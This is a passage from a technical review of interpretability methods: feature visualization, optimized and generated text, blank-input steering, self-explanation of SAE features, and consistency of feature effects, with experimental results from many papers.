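### Predicting activations from generated images

If a generated image captures what a feature responds to, it should help people predict how the feature responds to new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this for channels throughout Inception-V1. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs from ImageNet, which the network was trained on. One was among those that activated the channel most and the other among those that activated it least, and the participant had to pick the more activating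 one. Participants also saw reference images that activated the channel strongly and weakly, which were either natural photographs or images generated by the 2017 method.

The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with generated references and 92% of the time with natural ones. Without references, they were close to chance (50%). With natural references, they were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 participants produced the same ordering, and experts did no better than lay people. With only a single strongly activating reference, accuracy fell to 65% for generated images and 73% for natural ones.

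Generated images therefore contain information about a channel, but less than natural reference photographs do. The scores are weak evidence about ordinary photographs, because Borowski and colleagues chose the test photographs from the two extremes to make the task as easy as possible. The natural references may also have had an advantage that wouldn't extend to unfamiliar inputs. They came from the same collection as the test photographs, so a participant could choose correctly by matching a typical background, even if the background had no effect on the channel.

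### Comparing how the network processes the two kinds of image

A generated image could activate a unit through different units in earlier layers than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proposed a sanity check for this. They used the final units of Inception-V1, each of which stands for a known class, such as a type of cat. If a generated image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

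They picked ten classes at random and generated ten images for each. In every layer, they measured how similar two images' activations were by rank correlation, which compares the order of the values. They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For example, if the correlation in some layer was 0.6 for photographs of the same class, 0.4 for photographs of different classes, and 0.42 between photographs and generated images of the same class, the generated images would score 0.1.

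The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network's layers, meaning that photographs of a class were about as similar to generated images of that class as to photographs of something else. It rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures led to the same conclusion.

An ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain why generated images do so badly. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any off-distribution image would do as badly, using two further photograph collections, one of which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Even there, two photographs of the same class were much more similar than a photograph and a generated image, except in the last few layers.

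Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, because a drawing of a cat can be informative without the colours and textures of a photograph. The low scores in the middle layers are more worrying, since units there respond to things like parts of objects. However, the measure covers every unit at every position, including units that have no influence on the class. A generated image with cats' ears all over it might activate the ear detectors that matter and still score badly, because it activates them in unusual places and also activates many other units. The check therefore shows that the network as a whole processes the two kinds of image differently, but it is weaker evidence that the units responsible for recognising cats do so.

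Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to make its generated images misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs.

### Was Inception-V1 the problem?

Much of this evidence comes from one old network, Inception-V1, which may have been a poor choice. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread it. Its late layers looked like arbitrary mixtures of unrelated things, and researchers found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata now blames flaws in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak interpretability tools, which made those layers look even worse.

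His main evidence is a version of the network with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data as the original. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible. When he retrained the original architecture, the deep layers were still messy, but the least legible neurons he followed had spread during training into related subjects rather than random ones.

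Separate evidence from language models supports the view that neurons are more orderly than researchers thought. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result concerns neurons' effects and does not bear directly on generated images.

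Cammarata's argument only partly answers the sanity check. It is a good reason not to assume that other networks would fail, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ elsewhere. But Cammarata's complaint is about the late layers, whereas the sanity check gave its worst results in the first two thirds of the network and better ones near the end. The late layers could still contribute indirectly to those poor results, because the gradient for a class unit passes through them on its way back to the image. If they are disordered, they could lead the optimiser to strange images, which the earlier layers would then process strangely.

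A neuron that is easy to interpret may also still produce misleading generated images. Among real photographs, it could respond only to cats, yet it could also respond to some pattern of noise. If weak tools made the late layers look incoherent, as Cammarata says, that is another reason to distrust conclusions drawn from those tools. The most direct way to find out how much the architecture contributed would be to repeat Geirhos and colleagues' check on Cammarata's improved network.

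### What a maximum reveals about other inputs

Geirhos and colleagues proved a more basic limit that a better architecture would not remove. Suppose that a unit's activation is a function f with values between 0 and 1, and that a perfect optimiser finds the inputs where f is lowest and highest. A user receives only those two inputs and their activations, and has to predict f(x) for any other input x. Without looking at the images, the user can always guess halfway between the two activations and be wrong by at most half the range.

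By the theorem, no method of predicting a unit's activation from the two images can guarantee an error below half the unit's range for neural networks in general. For any unit and any method, there is another unit with exactly the same two extremes on which the method's worst error is at least that large.

The proof rests on a simple pair of functions. Let the input be a single number between 0 and 1, and let

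f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x).

Both f₁ and f₂ have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a user who sees only these extremes can't tell the functions apart. At x = 0.5, however, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both functions are simple enough for a network to compute with a few ReLU units.

Geirhos and colleagues also considered users who know something about f in advance, and users who only want to know whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

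| What the user knows about f | Guaranteed to predict f(x) well? | Guaranteed to tell which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It always rises, or always falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards everywhere) | No | No |
| It can change only so fast, with a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
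| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in a single input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

These worst-case results apply to the least favourable unit and input, which might be an image that no camera would produce. They don't show how often training leads to such units, so they are compatible with the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, in which people did well above chance. People can be right about many units even though the theorem rules out a guarantee, but Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell beforehand which units people will read correctly.

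A list of top-activating examples has the same limitation as a generated input, because two functions can share their ten highest peaks and differ everywhere else. The result is therefore not a reason to prefer top-activating examples.

If this analysis is right, simpler units should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues found some evidence that they are. Among 84 units, people did better on those whose gradient changed direction less in the first few steps of the optimisation (a rank correlation of −0.36). The evidence is preliminary, because people's performance had no clear relation to a measure of how straight the whole path was.

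### Generating text

Text adds a difficulty that images don't have. An optimiser can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't make the token "cat" slightly more like "dog". It has to replace the whole token with another from the model's vocabulary, which may contain many thousands.

A common solution, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to suggest replacement tokens. Each token corresponds to a list with a 1 at its own place in the vocabulary and 0s elsewhere. The model multiplies this list by a matrix to get the vector it works with. Because multiplication has a gradient, the optimiser can estimate how the activation would change if any other token took that position in the prompt. GCG starts from a random prompt. It then repeatedly picks a position, draws candidate tokens from those with the best estimates, runs the model on each new prompt and keeps the prompt with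 the highest activation.

The resulting prompts are usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended GCG to favour readable text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

f(t) − λ × (average surprise per token),

where f(t) is the feature's activation on the prompt t and surprise is high for tokens that the model considers unlikely. EPO maintains several prompts with different values of λ, so that the user gets a range from fluent prompts with weak activation to garbled prompts with strong activation. *ContextBench* (2025) offers a standard set of tasks for comparing methods of this kind.

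Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found that GCG's estimates are unreliable because they rely on gradients, which describe small changes, while replacing a token is a large one. The tokens with the best estimates were hardly more likely to improve the prompt than tokens ranked much lower, although the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Runs from the same starting prompt also reached final activations that typically differed by a fifth of the feature's highest activation in the dataset. One generated input is therefore weaker evidence for text than it was for Erhan's small image networks, where most starting points led to the same result.

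ADAPT, a method proposed by Cardoso and colleagues, first grows several separate groups of prompts from tokens that are likely under the model. It then replaces tokens, alternating between candidates from the gradient and candidates from the model. On 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70% of features and than EPO for 79%.

Readable text may not be worth pursuing. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations it reached and didn't make the prompts noticeably easier to interpret. Interpretability was instead associated with strong activation. Three raters judged prompts for 60 features, and GCG prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any dataset example were mostly clear despite being gibberish. But the raters could see an explanation of each feature and its top examples, so they were judging whether a known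 pattern was visible in the prompt, which is easier than finding the pattern from the prompt alone.

A newer approach is to train a language model to write the text. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, gave a copy of Qwen3.6-27B a direction and rewarded it for writing text that made the original model's activations point the same way. The text is about as fluent as ordinary web text. Anyone can run the original model on the text to check whether its activations match the direction, which is not possible with a description in words.

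With eight attempts per feature, this writer activated 89% of 512 SAE features that it had not seen in training. For about 30% of them, it produced a stronger activation than any in a corpus of ten million tokens. It failed to activate 6.5% of the features even with 64 attempts. The failure rate was 29% for features for lists and tables and 0.1% for features for topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that for some features the direction alone doesn't contain enough information about the context in which they fire.

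Labels written from the generated texts were too narrow. A language model using them to judge new passages recognised only 38% of those that activated the feature, compared with 71% when it used labels written from corpus examples. It was better at rejecting passages that didn't activate the feature when it used the labels from generated texts. The generated texts resembled one another more than the corpus examples did, because the training rewarded only the best match. Choosing a more varied set of generated texts didn't close the gap in recognition. The "buffer" label that Paulo and colleagues obtained from top examples alone had the same error in a milder form.

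Generated text did much better when the task was to identify a direction's main subject. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built directions for 334 concepts from texts with and without each concept. A judge who saw eight generated texts picked the right concept from ten candidates 96% of the time, compared with 61% for the best corpus examples. Each direction had one clear subject by construction, so the task didn't require the judge to find out how far a feature's meaning extends.

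In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) reversed the usual order by generating inputs from a neuron's label. AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a short description of each as its label. In the input-synthesis test, text written from these descriptions made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

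Activation on text written from a description is better evidence for a label than activation on an optimised prompt, because an optimiser can find a meaningless pattern that happens to activate the neuron. The written text can only draw on what the description contains. The test would still not catch a label that is too narrow, since text about buffers would strongly activate the "buffer" feature without revealing what else activates it.

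Tigges and colleagues' partial answer is that strong activations affect the model's predictions most. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. So a label that covers only strong activations may cover most of what a neuron does on ordinary text. But an average over ordinary text can hide rare cases where a weak activation matters. The result also may not apply to text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens, because such text is far from ordinary.

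## Switching a feature on in a blank input

Top-activating examples and generated inputs show what turns a feature on. To find out what the feature contributes once it is on, researchers can add it to a nearly blank input, such as a white image or an empty prompt, and look at the model's output. Any change in the output should then come from the feature. The method needs no collection of examples, and one run of the model per feature can be enough. But the model was probably never trained on a blank input with one strong feature in it.

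### Choosing the blank, the place and the strength

The researcher steers the blank input as described earlier, changing the activations h to h + c·d at each chosen position, where d is the feature's scaled decoder direction and c is the strength. The later layers then run as usual. In an image model, the positions are small patches of the picture, and the researcher can add the direction to all of them or to a few. The researcher normally adds it at the layer the SAE was trained on, since the direction was learned there.

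The strength c is harder to choose, because activation vectors are much longer in some layers than in others. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets c to α·n, where n is the average length of the activation vectors at the chosen positions. If three positions have vectors of length 80, 100 and 120, then n is 100, and α = 0.5 adds a vector of length 50 at each. This makes strengths comparable across layers, but the experimenter still has to choose α.

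### Labelling image features from a white image

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used this method on vision–language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model so that people can ask questions about pictures. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on a middle layer of the image encoder in two such models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. To label a feature, they gave the encoder a plain white image, added the feature's direction at every position, and asked the language model to describe the highlighted element in one sentence. They used a separate set of 500 features to choose how strongly to add the direction. Black images and random noise worked about as well as white images.

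For comparison, the same language model wrote labels from the five photographs where the feature had the highest average activation. In one version, called masks, the researchers hid every patch where the feature was inactive. In another, called heatmaps, they left the photographs whole and marked the active patches in green. In a hybrid method, they showed the model the five photographs with the feature's direction added to them.

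Ferrando and colleagues scored the labels in four ways. The first two scores use the test photographs that activated the feature most. For the first, a segmentation model outlined whatever fitted the label in these photographs, and the score is the intersection over union of the outlined area and the area where the feature was active. The second, the CLIP score, is the similarity between the label and the active areas, measured by a model that compares text with images. The other two scores use pictures that an image generator made from the label. One is the feature's average activation on these pictures. The other, AUROC, is the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a randomly chosen photograph does, so chance is 0.5.

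| Encoder | Source of the label | Intersection over union | AUROC | Activation on generated pictures | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | White image | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Gemma 3 | Top examples, masks | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 | Top examples, heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 3 | Hybrid, masks | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3 | Hybrid, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.189 |
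| InternVL3 | White image | 0.220 | 0.655 | 0.141 | 0.191 |
| InternVL3 | Top examples, masks | 0.224 | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.199 |
| InternVL3 | Top examples, heatmaps | 0.201 | 0.775 | 0.183 | 0.187 |
| InternVL3 | Hybrid, masks | 0.228 | 0.823 | 0.254 | 0.199 |
| InternVL3 | Hybrid, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.833 | 0.252 | 0.191 |

The white-image labels were about as good as the others at indicating where in a photograph a feature is active, but clearly worse as instructions for drawing a picture that activates it. The gap was smaller in a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder, where AUROC was 0.773 for white images, 0.782 for top examples with masks, and 0.857 for top examples with heatmaps.

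The results behind these averages vary a lot between features. Ferrando and colleagues picked the best label for each feature by ranking the three methods on every score. The hybrid won most often, but white images and top examples won about equally often.

A white image is not quite a neutral starting point. In a run without steering, the two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a blank white space, but the largest, which wrote the labels in the main experiment, described a stylised bird in flight. A labeller who skipped this check could easily attribute the bird to the feature being steered.

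Controls with random directions suggest that such inventions do not explain the main results. On 1,000 features, labels from the real directions had an AUROC of 0.691 and an average activation of 0.353. With random directions of the same length, the figures were 0.439 and 0.008. The feature's direction supplied information that the prompt and the white image did not, even though many of the labels were imprecise.

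Some of the imprecision probably comes from the language model that writes the description. Ferrando and colleagues kept the encoder and its features unchanged and tried language models with 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, and the scores rose steadily with model size. A poor label may therefore mean only that the language model was bad at describing an unfamiliar pattern of activity.

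### Backgrounds mistaken for animals

A white image is useful mainly because it has no background. Ferrando and colleagues use the term "contextual bias" for labels that describe something that merely tends to appear alongside whatever activates the feature. In one of their examples, the label from the photographs that most activated the feature described a bird perched on a branch among blossoms. The label from the white image described a dense cluster of thin branches with small dark berries, and the hybrid method gave "Flowering tree branch".

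To measure the bias, the researchers took the 300 features with the largest difference in intersection over union between white images and top examples. A language model sorted each label into background, animal or other. The researchers then counted the features whose white-image label was background but whose label from another method was animal.

| Method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| White image | 0 | 0 |
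| Top examples, masks | 23 | 19 |
| Top examples, heatmaps | 125 | 125 |
| Hybrid, masks | 12 | 13 |
| Hybrid, heatmaps | 116 | 117 |

The 125 cases are 41.7% of 300. The paper gives that percentage for InternVL3 but 47.7% for Gemma 3, which looks like a misprint.

Many of the 125 animal labels were probably wrong, because the white-image labels for these features had high intersection over union, meaning that the areas that fitted those labels matched the areas where the features were active. But the 300 features are the ones on which the methods differed most, so the result can't be used to estimate how common the bias is among the roughly 7,700 features that were ever active. The zero for white images also seems to follow from the counting rule, which starts with features that the white-image method called background. If that method labelled a feature as foliage when it really responds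 to birds, the feature would still count against the top examples.

The table also shows a simpler remedy, which is to hide the inactive patches. This cut the number of animal labels for Gemma 3 from 125 to 23, while adding the feature's direction to the heatmap photographs cut it only to 116. However, masks lowered the AUROC of top-example labels from 0.791 to 0.723. The hybrid with masks had only 12 animal labels and recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC, at 0.788.

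### Empty prompts in an image generator

When a model generates images, researchers can look at the result instead of asking for a description. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, which generates an image from a text prompt. They trained SAEs on four blocks, which are groups of layers through which the prompt influences the image. At each position, a block receives a vector x and normally adds an update u to it. The SAE represents u as a sum of features.

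In what they call an empty-prompt intervention, they run the model on an empty prompt and replace the block's output, x + u, with

x + γ·k·μ·d.

Here μ is the feature's average activation when it is on, k is the number of features the SAE allows on at once, and γ is a strength, usually set to 1. Because u is gone, all the block's other features are off, and the factor k is meant to make up for their absence. The dictionaries used for the published pictures had a k of 10, so a feature with an average activation of 2 would be set to 20 at every position in the image.

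They compared this with changing a feature while the model generates a picture from an ordinary prompt. The output is then

x + u + β·S·d,

where S is the feature's own activation at that position and β sets how much to strengthen or weaken it. Everything else in u stays, and nothing changes where the feature is inactive. One of their prompts asked for a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at a barbecue party.

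For the block that mainly controls composition, the two methods gave mostly consistent results. Switching on one of its features with an empty prompt often produced objects related to the feature's top examples. GPT-4o wrote captions for these features from images that activated them, without seeing the empty-prompt pictures. The average similarity between caption and picture was 0.19 for empty-prompt pictures and 0.21 for strongly activating images. Random images scored 0.12, and pictures generated directly from the caption scored 0.25.

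The empty prompt did not work for a block that adds local details. Its features had clear top examples, such as the buttons on a suit, collars and the upper parts of tents, and strengthening or weakening them in the sloth picture usually had the expected effect. With an empty prompt, the same features produced abstract images that Surkov and colleagues could not relate to anything else they knew about the features, so they left the method out for this block. They think these features often need suitable features in other blocks before they can affect the picture.

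In the block responsible for style, the difference came partly from where the feature was on. When the block's features were switched on everywhere with an empty prompt, they filled the picture with texture. These pictures had an average similarity of 0.20 to the word "texture", higher than the 0.18 for a collection of photographs of real textures. During normal generation, features from the same block changed the light, shadow or hair in one area and left most of the picture unchanged. Someone who saw only the empty-prompt pictures might label a lighting feature as a texture.

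The same problem could affect the white-image labels, because Ferrando and colleagues also added each direction at every position. They found that steering was particularly good at revealing low-level features such as repeating patterns and surface textures. Some of these labels did well on the four scores and are probably right, but others might describe what any direction looks like when it is added across a whole image.

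An empty prompt still produces a picture with content in it. With the random seed that Surkov and colleagues used, SDXL Turbo produced something like a painting of nature, mostly green and brown. The blocks they did not modify were still adding their own content.

In another image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering showed almost nothing about features that were easy to identify by other means. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) describes a feature whose top examples shared no object but were all arranged along a diagonal from top left to bottom right. Images optimised to activate it consisted of coloured strokes along the same diagonal, while steering gave a less informative, more uniform grey-beige pattern. For a feature that responded to human figures, steering mostly gave plain grey-blue images, although optimisation that started from steered images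 produced recognisable people. The steering strength, 500 times the feature's highest activation in the dataset, may be part of the reason.

### Asking a language model to define a feature

For text, a researcher can put a feature in place of a word and ask the model what the word means. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, gave Gemma 2B a fixed prompt asking for the meaning of the word "X". They replaced the activations at the position of the X, in an early layer, with the feature's decoder direction multiplied by a scale. The model then completed the definition. The prompt is the same for every feature, so differences between the definitions should come from the features, even though the prompt is not blank.

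If the scale was too low, the model gave contradictory definitions, and if it was too high, the definitions were vague enough to fit almost any word. The best scale varied from feature to feature. Kharlapenko and colleagues chose it automatically, using a combined measure of how closely the activations at the end of the prompt matched the feature's direction and how uncertain the model's prediction was for the first token of the definition. Another language model rated the three best-ranked definitions for each feature as agreeing with the existing top-example label about 54% of the time.

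The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements by hand, though these came from a version of the test that used definitions at all 32 scales. They counted twice, once leniently and once strictly. The lenient count accepted a definition that conveyed the meaning of the word that activates the feature. For instance, one feature activated on the word "compile", and the model described compiling without using the word.

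| Verdict on the 100 disagreements | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's own definition was right | 33 | 20 |
| Only the top-example label was right | 9 | 21 |
| Both were right | 30 | 29 |
| Both were right, but the good definition ranked below the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both were wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature was hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

In about a third of the cases there was no real disagreement. Where only one method was right, the model's own definitions were right far more often by the lenient count, and the methods tied by the strict count. The comparison also favored the model's own definitions because the top-example labels came from an older model, GPT-3.5, which had seen only a few examples per feature.

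Asking the model for a feature's meaning works badly when the feature responds to spelling. One feature fired on words beginning with "Char", but the model's definitions included a gift, apparently from "charity", and something pleasant or charming. A reader couldn't infer the trigger from these. A second prompt, which asked the model to repeat "X" four times, recovered the letters more often.

The fixed prompt can also affect the answer. In a comment on the post, a reader reported that replacing "word" with "concept" or "number" changed some definitions at higher scales. Definitions also drifted towards letters of the alphabet, which the reader traced to the placeholder "X". *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* describes a related method in which the model defines a made-up token built from a feature's direction. This method gave no useful results until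 the average of all the model's token vectors was added to the direction, so the blank that worked was an average token.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested self-explanation on 1,550 features of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the model without further training, using the best of five scales for each feature, to two alternatives. One reused the label of the most similar feature in a labelled set. The other was a copy of the model trained on a large set of other features and their labels.

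| Method | Similarity to the existing label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained self-explanation | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Copying the most similar feature's label | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Trained explainer | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| The existing labels themselves | 100 | 43.3 |

Untrained self-explanation did slightly better than copying on the simulation score (multiplied by 100 here), but was far behind it in similarity to the existing labels. Part of the similarity gap may therefore reflect a different choice of what to describe rather than a failure to describe the feature.

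Training clearly helps, but it also makes agreement with top-example labels less informative. Meng and colleagues trained the later layers of Gemma 3 models to turn a direction into a label, using labels that a language model had filtered for quality. Their best model agreed with the existing label for 52% of new features that met the same quality standard and 56% of those that met a stricter one. Agreement was lower for features from late layers. Meng and colleagues point out that the existing labels are inferred from activating examples, not established facts. A model trained to reproduce them could also learn their systematic errors, such as being too narrow, which would increase agreement without making its labels more accurate.

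### Scoring a feature on a neutral prompt

Instead of asking for a definition, a researcher can read the feature's effect from the probabilities of the next token. The output score of Arad and colleagues, mentioned earlier, does this with one neutral prompt and the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction favours most. If the best-ranked of them has rank r among the V tokens in the vocabulary and probability p, they compute

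P = (1 − r/V)·p,

and the output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. Suppose that V is 1,000 and that amplifying the feature moves its best token from rank 500 and probability 0.0001 to rank 1 and probability 0.6. P then rises from 0.00005 to 0.5994, and the score is about 0.6. The input score involves no steering and compares the same list of 20 with the tokens that activate the feature.

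Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 features in each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. The output score counts only the tokens on the feature's own list, so a feature that scores near zero can still affect the output. An early feature's contribution passes through many later layers, which can turn it into something else, as when the "primary" feature made the model repeat "school".

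A few features score high on both measures and behave similarly. One, with an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22, fires on "contact", which is also at the top of its list. Steering with it produced text full of the word "lenses". The model seems to continue from the word the feature represents, and "contact" would be a misleading description of the output.

Arad and colleagues tested whether the score applies beyond its one prompt by steering with the same features in texts that began with 50 different openings and counting how often tokens from the feature's list appeared. These tokens appeared an average of 0.5 to 0.6 times per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 times for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random did not significantly change the average. This is some evidence that the effect extends to other text, but the count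 uses the same list of tokens as the score.

AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, is a more independent test. It grades whether the steered text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction. Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores makes SAE steering two to three times as effective on it, though the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline.

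| Steering with SAE features in Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues' rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Their rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Gain over the published result | 2.9 times | 3.4 times |
| Gain over their own rerun | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |

Their own rerun is the fairer baseline, since it used the same instructions and grading as the filtered result. They suggest that the published figures were lower because the sample of instructions was different or the language model that did the grading was unstable. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features fail the cut-off, so the higher average is for an easier set of concepts. The neutral prompt helped identify features that steer well elsewhere, but in layer 31 it helped only a little.

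### What a blank can hide

Using a blank input to remove everything except the feature isolates the feature's effect only if effects simply add up. They did not in the invented two-unit network described earlier, and the detail features in SDXL Turbo are a practical example. A feature that copies or looks up content elsewhere in the text would have nothing to copy or look up in a blank input.

White, black and noisy images gave similar results, which shows that the labels did not depend on the colour white. But none of these blanks contains a suit, so testing a feature for buttons on all three would still miss anything the feature does only when a suit is present.

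Agreement between a blank-input label and a top-example label is better evidence, because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. Birds that often appear in photographs of branches can distort the top-example label but not the blank-input label, which can instead be wrong because of an odd reaction to a white image. Ferrando and colleagues found, for both encoders, that the closer a feature's two labels were in meaning, the better its top-example label scored on generated pictures. The labels are not fully independent, since the same language model wrote both. Features for familiar objects may also be easier to label by any method, which would account for some of the correlation.

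Disagreement between the two labels is much harder to interpret. The top-example label may describe the background, or the blank input may lack something the feature depends on. Both labels may also be right, as with the feature that fires on business competition and promotes the concept of war. Settling the matter requires returning to real inputs. For the feature that might be about birds or branches, photographs of bare branches and of birds in flight would show which one activates it. Strengthening or weakening the feature in a photograph that contains both would show which one it affects.

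## Comparing a feature's effects across real inputs

A blank input gives only one measurement of a feature's effect. To find out whether the effect is the same in ordinary use, researchers change the feature in many real inputs and check whether the resulting changes in the logits point in the same direction. If they do, a description of the effect in one input should hold for the others. If they don't, the feature may have no stable role, or it may have a stable role that affects the logits differently in each input.

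### Measuring whether effects agree

Suppose that a researcher steers at one position in context i, changing the activations h to h + c·d as before. Let Fᵢ(h) be the logits that the later layers produce from h when everything else comes from context i. The effect is then

Δᵢ = Fᵢ(h + c·d) − Fᵢ(h).

For a small change, calculus gives a useful approximation. If entry k of h changes by c·dₖ, the logit of token t changes by about c·dₖ times the rate at which that logit responds to that entry. Adding up these contributions over all entries gives the change in one logit. The Jacobian Jᵢ is the table of all the rates, with a row for each token and a column for each entry of h, so that

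Δᵢ ≈ c·Jᵢd.

The direction d is the same in every context, but the Jacobian varies because the later layers contain nonlinearities and attention. The feature's effects agree across contexts only if the different Jacobians map d the same way. Ablation fits the same formula, with c equal to minus the feature's activation.

In the invented two-unit network from the first section, the Jacobian is a pair of slopes. In the first real context, raising x from 0 raises A at a rate of 1 and doesn't change B, so the approximation for a strength of 2 is 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which is correct. In the blank context, both units start below their thresholds, so both slopes are 0 and the approximation predicts no change. The real change is (1, 1), because the push is large enough to move both units over their thresholds. A result for a small change may therefore be wrong for the much larger changes that people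 use in steering.

A simple measure of agreement is the cosine similarity of two effects, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The average over all pairs of n contexts is

C = (1 / n(n−1)) · Σ cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The invented network's effects in its two real contexts are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so C is 0. The blank context's effect of (1, 1) has a cosine of 2 / (2 × √2) ≈ 0.71 with each of the real effects. Including it raises C to (0 + 0.71 + 0.71) / 3 ≈ 0.47. The feature looks more consistent because of an input unlike the real ones, so a value of C means little without a description of the contexts used to compute it.

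A low value of C can also have several causes. If a feature pushes the logits in one direction in 32 contexts and in exactly the opposite direction in 32 others, C is about −0.02, almost the same as for 64 unrelated effects. But the opposing effects follow a simple pattern that a label could describe if someone worked out what determines the sign.

### Features for facts and features for operations

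Hoang and colleagues compared effects this way for thousands of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, to see whether the value-like and pointer-like features described earlier behave differently. They used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features and trained on the model's activations after layer 12. The types were ReLU; TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features; and Matryoshka Batch TopK, which learns several nested dictionaries at once.

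For each context, they ran the later layers twice, once on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and once on the same reconstruction without the feature. Comparing the second run with the model's original activations would have included the SAE's reconstruction error in the feature's apparent effect. They kept up to 64 contexts per feature, all with the feature active, and classified a feature only if at least eight of its effects were usable.

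The features came from five tasks. In the copying task, the prompt contains a run of random words, such as "attorney impair georgia all berry", followed by "enlarged". The run appears again later, and the model has to supply "enlarged". In the second task, Word Content, the prompt gives arbitrary rules, for example that "produce" and "smell" together go with "find", and the model has to apply them to a list that also contains irrelevant words. The third task uses rules about invented words ("Every storpist is a stopin"). The fourth is translation, which mixes the two kinds of feature, since the prompt determines the language but the model must have learned in training that the German for "apple" is "Apfel". In the fifth, the model has to name the country a city is in.

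For each of the first four tasks, Hoang and colleagues built 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, grouped into 1,000 families whose prompts shared a template or a set of rules. They counted a feature as pointer-like if it was active just before the answer in at least 90% of all prompts, and if it also reached 90% within at least 90% of the families. A feature for a particular word could not meet these thresholds because the words changed between prompts.

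The value-like features came from a search for the SAE features that carry a city's country. The aim was to find a small set of features whose values, when copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answers about other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris. For the ReLU SAE, the search selected 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary, so many of them probably have little to do with countries.

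They then classified each feature by the overall pattern of its effects. A feature counted as having one consistent direction if the mean pairwise cosine of its effects was at least 0.80. Otherwise, its effects could point in both directions along one line, form a few clusters, stay mostly within a few dimensions, or spread over many dimensions ("diffuse"). Effects that fitted none of these descriptions were labelled "undefined".

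| Features | Classified | One direction | Two signs or clusters | A few dimensions | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 12 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 11 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
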